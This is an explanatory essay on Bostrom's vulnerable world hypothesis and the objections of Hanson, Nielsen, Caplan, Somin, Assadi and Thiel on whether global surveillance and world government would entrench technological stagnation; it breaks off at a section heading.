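# Would global AI governance entrench stagnation? Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics

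## Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this version of the claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and argued that it gives a reason to favour worldwide surveillance and a global authority able to bind states. Critics fear that such an authority would end progress. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early draft in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted the wisdom of relying so heavily on governance, and the investor Peter Thiel treats the paper as an example of how fear of catastrophe leads to a world state. Bostrom shares part of the worry. He defines an existential catastrophe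 as human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and he includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have reached. In 2023 he said that never developing advanced AI would be tragic. The dispute is over whether the surveillance and global governance he describes would cause such stagnation.

The fear is older than the name. The entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the discussion site LessWrong traces an early version to Bertrand Russell's address to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom added definitions, a classification of the dangers, and an argument about what would make the world safe.

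### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, humanity cannot put it back.

Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In this scenario, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them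 why, which spreads the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would eventually guess the reason. It could confiscate window panes, but shards of glass would remain for decades. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

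Physics did not turn out that way, but nobody could have known this in advance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, though he knew explosives well and had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, at which point one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. Still, the example counters the argument that we would surely have found a black ball by now, because a search guided by understanding can find things that chance does not.

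### What the hypothesis claims

Stated exactly, the hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is the present world order, and it has three features:

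1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake. Global governance here covers anything that could do so, from treaties to a single dominant power, with a world government as its strongest form.
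3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom notes that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

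Bostrom deliberately sets the bar below extinction because he is asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. He thinks people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. But humanity could recover from devastation on this scale, but not from permanent stagnation, which is irreversible by definition. Accepting the hypothesis at the lower bar therefore does not show that the danger outweighs a small chance of a regime that never ends. Showing that would require the stronger version, which Bostrom defines but sets aside, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe.

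Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It is hard to see what would settle the question. Nielsen points out that the claim concerns all possible future technologies, which are too many to explore, and that even the invention of one ruinous device would not show that ruin had been close to inevitable. He proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to arrive even under present institutions, and he observes that most people who work on advanced technology assume something like it without argument.

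### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to create this vulnerability, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last long, because it would take only one such group.

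In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with quite ordinary motives cause the destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, both superpowers could count on having enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, largely because of missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, the side that fired first would have survived relatively unharmed, and each side would have known that the other knew this.

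In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. This could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the emissions now expected to warm the planet by about 3°C warmed it by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause a catastrophe alone, but each would have a reason to keep emitting.

A Type-0 vulnerability is one in which a technology causes catastrophe by accident. A physics experiment might convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet, even though every analysis had put the chance near zero. Scientists have made serious errors in such calculations before. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

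Bostrom lists AI as a possible source of Type-2a vulnerability, alongside biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones, because it might give states strong incentives to do enormous harm. In a note, he adds the case of a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The danger in such a race comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors, and Bostrom doubts that surveillance of ordinary citizens would do much to change those incentives. He thinks stronger domestic control could even make conflict between states worse, as it did when modern states learned to tax and conscript.

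### Two exits he thinks too narrow

The hypothesis predicts devastation only under certain conditions, so the world can avoid it by changing any of them. It can restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". Inventive activity would have to stop nearly everywhere, and if it did, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He concedes in a note that even a delay does harm if the world is "bleeding" value in the meantime. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if every possible invention eventually arrives, because it is better to have good monitoring of disease outbreaks before cheap DNA synthesis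 than after it. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build.

The principle requires some idea of a ball's colour before anyone draws it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up too early on predicting the colour. He compares the task to the work of a good mechanic, who knows what each group of parts in a car does and which groups tend to fail, without knowing every part. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, so that humanity can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. This is a sensible research programme, but as a substitute for governance it faces two problems that Bostrom had already raised about risk assessment. It lowers risk only if somebody acts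 on it, and a published list of ways to end civilization is itself dangerous.

Nielsen also objects that Bostrom addresses the principle to altruistic researchers, funders and legislators, although markets supply too little safety because it is largely a public good. Nielsen would therefore look for ways to make protective work profitable, such as taxing the harms that AI companies cause. Bostrom concedes a more basic limit: the time gained by reordering inventions does not help where attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

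Changing motives could help somewhat among states. The possibility of a safe first strike would alarm nobody if rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom expects little from it against Type-1 dangers, and a short calculation shows why. Let N be the number of culprits needed to devastate civilization with some new weapon. N is unknown beforehand but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Suppose the apocalyptic residual contains 10,000 people who can use the weapon, so that devastation follows whatever N is. If the residual is halved to 5,000, civilization escapes only if N lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of the four orders of magnitude, so the risk falls by 0.30/4, or about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom's own guess of a 5 or 10 per cent reduction corresponds to a spread of six or three orders of magnitude, respectively.

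This argument depends entirely on spreading N evenly on a log scale. If N were spread evenly on an ordinary scale, halving the residual would halve the risk. Bostrom defends the log scale on the grounds that nobody can say whether the next terrible weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, and under that much ignorance it seems the fairer choice. The log scale also weakens the objection in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that few people want a global catastrophe, since a few may be enough to cause one.

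Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule makes people hate the world, so creeping surveillance could instead enlarge the residual, the group of would-be destroyers it is meant to stop. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution has destroyed her family. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. On the same assumptions, doubling the residual adds at most about 7.5 percentage points to the risk. Repression would have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times over to outweigh the benefit of effective policing.

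### Policing everyone, everywhere

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment deters. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so one in a million is about 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, states would have to stop practically all of them before they acted.

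Bostrom describes what such surveillance might look like in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions and upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own adequate sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

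Bostrom imagines a price of US$140 per person per year, at which the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on how GDP is measured. The United Nations' *Growing at a slower pace* (2019) gave the world population as 7.7 billion, so the total cost in 2019, the year Bostrom's paper was published, would have been about $1.08 trillion. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output that year was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for goods being cheaper in poorer countries, output was $140.6 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent.

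| Year | Yearly cost at $140 a head | Share of world GDP, market rates | Share of world GDP, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

So the statement held in 2019 only at purchasing power parity. For 2026 it holds on both measures, if the $140 is not adjusted for inflation. Market rates are arguably the better guide to the cost of cameras and data centres, which countries buy on world markets. The share would also be higher than average in poor countries, reaching 14 per cent where output is $1,000 a head. These points do not defeat the argument, because $140 is what Bostrom supposes the cost might fall to, not an estimate of the cost today. He adds that at such a price the system might pay for itself by reducing crime.

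Policing within states is not enough if one state declines to do it. If a single person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom likens such a country, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists. A global institution would have to compel it to monitor its citizens. The same institution could settle the first-strike problem by ordering all nuclear weapons dismantled and sending inspectors.

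The capacity Bostrom asks for is narrower than general world government. Within each state, it must stop the few acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. Internationally, it must prevent great-power war and arms races in weapons of mass destruction, handle the worst problems of the global commons, and regulate the development and deployment of potential black balls. States could still disagree about everything else. In theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan in an emergency would be enough, since the hypothesis does not require the arrangement to be legitimate.

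Bostrom thinks that with both capacities in place, most vulnerabilities would be manageable and it would be "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world. He presents the regime as the alternative to stopping development. Accidents of the strangelet kind would remain, because in these cases, by definition, even a fully coordinated world would go ahead after looking at the evidence.

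### Building it before the danger shows

Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue against waiting to act until a black ball comes into view. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible, and eliminating most of the weapons would have cut the risk and saved trillions of dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Agreements take time to negotiate, and one government may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. He does cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a success.

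A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a threat could emerge with very little warning. If a laboratory published a paper and a blogger worked out how anyone could turn the result into a weapon, the authorities would have only days or hours to act. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to impose it, and he quotes a warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs and showing each official only the information a decision requires. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

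Nielsen disagrees with Bostrom about timing. He thinks such an extreme remedy is best considered when the hypothesis is very probably true and some catastrophic technology is imminent. That would be too late if Bostrom is right about lead times, but if Bostrom is wrong, building early risks tyranny for little gain. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees both for liberty and against catastrophe, but he offers it as a research question and has no design.

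Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether, on balance, the world should adopt them. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and tighter rules for firms that supply them.

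Bostrom briefly lists the drawbacks. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believe that everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional. Global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity among states, and a distant institution might drift from the public interest or become bureaucratic. The gravest risk is that a world government could fall to a pernicious ideology or a special interest. It might then never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way, which Bostrom writes could mean "game over for political progress". He does not extend this argument to technology, but a regime that could regulate development races and forbid political experiments could also forbid inventions.

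## How a global regime could stop innovation

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of global governance. In the working paper he explained that they were "already rather well known and widely appreciated", a remark Hanson objected to in a November 2018 reply. Scholars have long studied the benefits and drawbacks of stronger governance, and Hanson argued that anyone who extends their work to future technology should look as hard for new drawbacks as for new advantages. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has proposed several such drawbacks, from slow decay to a government that works too well.

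Hanson also doubted that the danger is growing. Many people in technology said that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, planes or computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. That looks too strong, given what one person can do with an automatic rifle. Anders Sandberg offered better support with an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

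The flat record of harm is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because in his easy-bomb story nothing gets gradually worse before the fatal discovery. AI may also remove the obstacle that Sandberg pointed to, the need for a support team, by letting a few people do what once took many. Hanson wrote before AI systems could do skilled hacking or answer expert questions in biology, and the capabilities of 2025 and 2026 make the flat record a poor guide to the future. However, tests of these systems measure what a user could do, while Hanson asked for a record of growing harm.

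He also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely catastrophes that call for more governance have to be weighed against those that call for less, and nobody has a good way of doing it. He thought governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave the policy response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology as a case worth studying. He did not oppose governance itself, but suggested improving institutions first, so that the world could have more of the benefits of governance without the drawbacks.

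### Slower growth, bans and lock-in

"Stagnation" can mean slower growth, a ban that stops particular technologies while the rest advance, or a political order that becomes impossible to reverse.

Slower growth delays prosperity but does not prevent it. A world economy growing at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 still becomes ten times as large, but in 231 years rather than 116. A ban deprives people of whatever the forbidden technology would have brought, for as long as the ban holds. Lock-in could make a slowdown or a ban permanent. Either would therefore be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if nobody could ever undo it and most of humanity's potential depended on what it prevented.

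In the United States, regulation stalled nuclear power while other industries kept innovating. The research group AI Impacts, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The listener might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants became unprofitable. AI Impacts concedes that the 45-year gap is slightly unfair, because work on the plant finished in 2023 began in 2013. In 1973 the government projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Economic growth was probably slower than it would have been with cheap nuclear power.

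### Rules that become too tangled to change

Hanson calls the slowest mechanism rot. *Will World Government Rot?* starts with old software. Programmers add features and adapt the code to new machines, usually in a hurry, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work, so people make fewer of them. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but somebody usually ends up rewriting the system from scratch. Hanson thinks legal codes age in the same way. The emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, Napoleon later adapted the result, and European conquest spread it around the world.

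Rot would directly slow growth. Programmers can discard old software and customers can leave an old firm, but a world government would have no outside rival ready to replace it. Hanson adds that a government without external competition is freer to suppress dissent and to focus on internal struggles over money and position.

He cites *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which found that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, and other research which found that older firms grow more slowly. Theorists had given reasons to expect the death rate to rise with age too, for instance that ageing firms accumulate rules and stale relationships with customers and suppliers. If the death rate stays level while growth falls, a firm can become sluggish without becoming more likely to die, and a world government that did the same would be worse than one that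 collapsed.

The analogy is still loose. A stagnating firm has competitors trying to take its customers, while a world government would contain many markets, universities and national governments that could remain lively. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions are more like a single organism, which decays, or an open industry, which renews itself. He wonders whether keeping them simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

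Bostrom's minimal institution, with authority only over a few grave dangers, looks like that kind of design, but keeping it minimal would be difficult. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, points out that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia all gained power over time, often during crises, despite federal constitutions. An institution meant to prevent catastrophe could usually cite a crisis to justify expanding its powers.

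### Regulators who copy one another

A technology can also stall everywhere without a world government. Hanson begins *The World Forager Elite* (2020) by asking why, if American regulation held back nuclear power and aircraft, no other country seized the advantage.

Hanson argues that regulators belong to a worldwide culture. Influential people in different countries talk to one another until they agree, and officials then follow. If something goes wrong, a regulator who departed from the consensus takes far more blame than one who did what everyone else does. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers, who settle a dispute by gossiping until they reach a view that everyone then follows.

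Hanson cites human cloning as one example. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against it, but China did not. He also cites Covid. In early 2020, health authorities planned to treat the virus much as they had treated earlier ones, but most of the world then switched to lockdowns and masks. Hanson thinks no strong new evidence justified the switch. He also complained that authorities everywhere had rejected challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

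Some of these cases support Hanson's argument better than others. He allows that the great powers had special reasons to control nuclear technology, because it is close to weapons technology, and that few countries could have built reactors on their own. People in many countries may share moral objections to cloning without having copied them from anyone. AI Impacts offers a different explanation for why technologies stall worldwide. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation breaks up such a cluster, it seldom reassembles abroad. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. China also runs an experimental molten-salt reactor that produces 2 megawatts of heat, based on the design of an American one that produced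 7 megawatts in the 1960s.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is a ban or near-ban that people can reverse. Hanson observes that in such a world policy varies far more over time than from place to place, since elites do sometimes change their minds, though not necessarily for good reasons. A reader of his post remarked that regulators who are too lax face consequences after a disaster, but it is hard to see what would penalize those who are too strict. The public never sees the inventions that strict rules prevented. A formal global authority would make this worse mainly by stopping a lone country willing to allow what the others ban.

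### One authority that must never fail

Hanson thinks central decision-making is dangerous even if each decision is very likely to be sound. *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* opens with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To reach 83, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would face the same cumulative risk of destroying civilization, whether on purpose or through some other failure of reasoning.

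If each period carries an independent chance p of a fatal decision, the chance of surviving n periods is (1−p)ⁿ. For an even chance of survival, p must be no more than about 0.69/n, or 0.07 per cent a month over a thousand months. Hanson's extreme case is a universal government whose mood changes every second and which has to last a trillion years, so it would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row.

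A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought a government would have to stay suicidal for a whole year to go through with it, and borrowed an individual suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year, or 0.0134 per cent. At that rate, civilization has a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. There is no reason to think individual suicide rates apply to governments, so the calculation only illustrates how small risks add up. Somin reasons in the same way about a democratic world government with a 1 per cent yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship. The chance of that happening within a century is 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent Somin gives, which is the chance of avoiding it.

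The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls. If it began at 0.0134 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance of lasting forever would be about 97 per cent. Another commenter objected that political moods shift slowly, and that constitutions require a shift to last for years before it has much effect.

The more serious problem is with Hanson's remedy, a decentralized world in which other powers can replace one that destroys itself. This works only if the destruction stays local, and the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies for which it would not. If ten independent powers each had the same 0.0134 per cent yearly chance of destroying everyone, civilization would have about one chance in 670,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Hanson accepts that a large enough power could destroy civilization when it destroys itself. By this calculation, civilization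 would then be more likely to survive with fewer such powers.

The calculation also concerns extinction, which is permanent, whereas a later government might repeal a mistaken ban. The risk of stagnation therefore depends as much on the chance of repealing a bad ban as on the chance of imposing one. Suppose a world authority imposes a disastrous ban with a yearly probability p of 0.0134 per cent and, once the ban is in force, repeals it with a yearly probability q of 1 per cent. In the long run, the ban is in force for p/(p+q) of the time, or about 1.3 per cent. If q is zero, the authority eventually imposes the ban and never repeals it.

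### A regime that works too well

Hanson thinks existing kinds of government are too incompetent to manage a whole world, and that a world government of that kind probably would not last long. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a capable government with the wrong goal. He has in mind futarchy, his own proposal, in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He still hopes that a large futarchy with a good long-term goal could prevent the collapse of civilization. But one given the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy might be very good at blocking rivals, and humanity could meanwhile shrink "comfortably toward extinction".

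That would be lock-in. He has also long worried that a world government might forbid space colonization. Such a ban would cover only one activity, but the loss would be enormous if it lasted.

In a preview of a book chapter, published on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan attributed this to the problem of succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. What they learn tends to demoralize them. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals and could keep its successors ignorant. Caplan therefore regarded any movement towards world government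 as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological danger.

Somin adds that rivals can defeat a totalitarian state in war, as they did Nazi Germany, and can take in people who flee. Under a world government there would be "nowhere else to go". One of Caplan's readers reasonably objected that a world ruler would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. But a ruler can invent domestic enemies, and a regime founded on fear of the apocalyptic residual would already have some.

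Caplan's argument is about free societies surviving somewhere, so how far it applies to Bostrom's proposal depends on what states could still decide for themselves. If they kept their own constitutions, economies and schools, there would still be freer countries to learn from and flee to. But Bostrom's global institution would require every government to monitor its citizens closely, including governments that already oppress them. Compulsory surveillance everywhere would put the survival of free societies at risk even without a single world state.

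### What the historical record supports

Hanson later added a study of premodern states to his post on rot. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis, which measures how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, a 2025 BBC article by members of the team, describes their own dataset of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A second database of 291 states showed the same pattern. The pattern persisted when they left out dynasties, which often fall to quarrels over succession. An "ending" could be anything from a coup to a collapse in which government and writing disappeared for good and the population fell.

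Two other studies found no effect of age. An earlier one covered 42 empires, and Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* covered 87 civilizations from a list by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors. Harper found a constant risk of 0.35 per cent a year, which implies that half of all civilizations end within about 198 years, not the 82 that Harper gives. The study by Scheffer and colleagues is larger and drew on two databases, so its result deserves more weight, but it does not identify a cause. Scheffer also told Resource, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that the form of government made very little difference and that modern states may behave differently.

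None of this measures innovation, so it cannot show that old states invent less. It is more relevant to whether a world government would last, and it counts against permanent stagnation. Even at Harper's constant rate, a state has only a 3 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Premodern states could be conquered by their neighbours, but a state may not need such neighbours to collapse. In the simulation described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, the largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, and all of them still collapse from within because the elite outgrows the positions available to it. The model assumes that mechanism and covers only agrarian societies. A regime with automated surveillance might escape this kind of collapse.

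The best-known historical argument about unity and invention compares China with Europe. Some historians credit Europe's rise to its division into many states, where an explorer or inventor refused by one ruler could try another, as Columbus did. China's Ming dynasty stopped its treasure fleets in the early 1400s, and no rival Chinese court could send them out again. AI Impacts estimates that this delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. The delay ended because China did not govern Europe, and critics of world government worry that it would leave no outside state to end such a delay. Yet unity does not always stifle invention. Both gunpowder and woodblock printing date from the Tang dynasty, which ruled a united China. Chinese dynasties were also temporary. Chi Xu, another of Scheffer's co-authors, puts their upper limit over the past two millennia at around 300 years in Washington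 State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

Modern treaties suggest that states can restrict one thing without restricting everything. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Bostrom also counts as a success, curbed ozone-depleting chemicals through an agreement among sovereign governments and left industry free to look for substitutes. Somin concludes that the world can solve such problems without a world government. The protocol is a favourable case, though, because factories are much easier to watch than a few people in a laboratory. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but went on developing them, the kind of failure that leads Bostrom to ask for surveillance.

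Most of the technological pauses that AI Impacts has collected lasted about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about a ban meant to last a thousand. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would be any better at sustaining such a ban, since every institution has to persuade the next generation that it is worth maintaining. This is Caplan's succession problem, and as before, the outcome depends on whether technology can solve it.

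### The future that competition might choose

Hanson and Caplan both rely on competition to correct mistakes. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can also lead to a future almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone ended up farming, though no one had decided that humanity should.

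Something similar could happen to digital minds, which could copy and modify themselves quickly. Those that worked hardest might displace the rest. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might lose consciousness if it brought no economic advantage. Competition can also produce lock-in. Assadi thinks rapid technological change currently prevents any one set of practices from winning permanently, because the conditions for success keep shifting. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices could spread everywhere and stay there.

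Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could coordinate strongly without a world government, as they did over the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If all three are absent, an evolutionary future looks hard to avoid, so its probability is at least the product of three chances: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given that, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given both. Someone who put each at 70 per cent would have to accept at least a 34 per cent chance of such a future. Assadi recommends no particular figures, and he leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be.

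This weakens the case for relying on rivalry, but it does not make world government safe. Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition from eroding human values may fail or increase other risks. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition would shape most of the remaining time.

Assadi's explanation of how a global regime could last closely matches Caplan's fear. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Leaders who did not age could stay in power indefinitely, and advanced AI systems could preserve a set of goals exactly, or be reset if they drifted. Assadi counts these among the technologies that might let humanity choose its future, but they would also let a regime keep to a bad choice after everyone who made it had changed their mind or died.

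## Thiel's argument that fear of catastrophe leads to a world state

Hanson and Caplan are mainly concerned with what a world government would do once it existed. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, asks why people would ever accept one, and his answer is fear. He has developed the idea since 2024 in interviews, private lectures and two essays. He mostly uses the language of biblical prophecy, but the argument is political and has five steps:

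1. Outside computing, technological progress has slowed since about 1970, largely because people came to fear what technology could do.
2. Constant talk of nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and dangerous AI makes people want "peace and safety" above everything else.
3. These dangers cross borders, so the default answer is one government for the whole world.
4. Nothing outside that government could check it, so it would become totalitarian.
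5. It would owe its power to the fear of technology, so it would hold technology still.

Thiel also thinks stagnation leads back to tyranny. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he said that people in a society without growth fight over their shares "because the pie won't grow", and that their politics becomes more autocratic.

The first step is open to dispute. The Nation (2025) reports that Thiel dates the slowdown to the 1970s and sees it in economic growth, scientific discovery and the general culture. American nuclear power fits his explanation well. His example of Concorde's retirement fits less well, because the aircraft was expensive to run and too few people bought tickets. Growth may also have slowed because scientists made the easier discoveries first.

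Thiel told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025 that without AI "there's just nothing going on". He guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, which might not be enough to end the stagnation. AI has advanced a lot since then. If it speeds up the other sciences, the slowdown may be ending, and a worldwide ban on AI would sacrifice far more progress than Thiel's estimate implies.

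### The religious terms

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a final ruler who imitates Christ and takes over the world shortly before it ends. Thiel applies the word to a person, an ideology or a system, and in this argument it means a totalitarian world state. He uses Armageddon, the last battle in the Book of Revelation, to mean the destruction of civilization by nuclear weapons, engineered disease or AI. The katechon, a Greek word from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, is whatever restrains the Antichrist. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, quotes Thiel describing it to the economist Tyler Cowen as the force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state".

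He thinks anti-communism played this part during the Cold War. Today he sees the United States as the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because a country strong enough to prevent a world state could also run one. Without the theology, his claim is that fear of disaster could lead people to create an authority they can never remove, and that some independent power has to resist it.

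Thiel calls "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, the Antichrist's slogan. In the verse, Paul warns that destruction will surprise people while they are saying these words, and he does not mention an Antichrist. The verse could equally apply to a company that assures the public its AI is safe, but Thiel's political argument does not depend on it.

The 1946 film *One World or None* urged the United Nations to take control of atomic energy. Thiel thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is the same question in other words. The one use of his biblical vocabulary is that it presents world government as an evil too, so people look for a third way instead of accepting world government as the only sane answer.

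### From the Hoover interview to Rome

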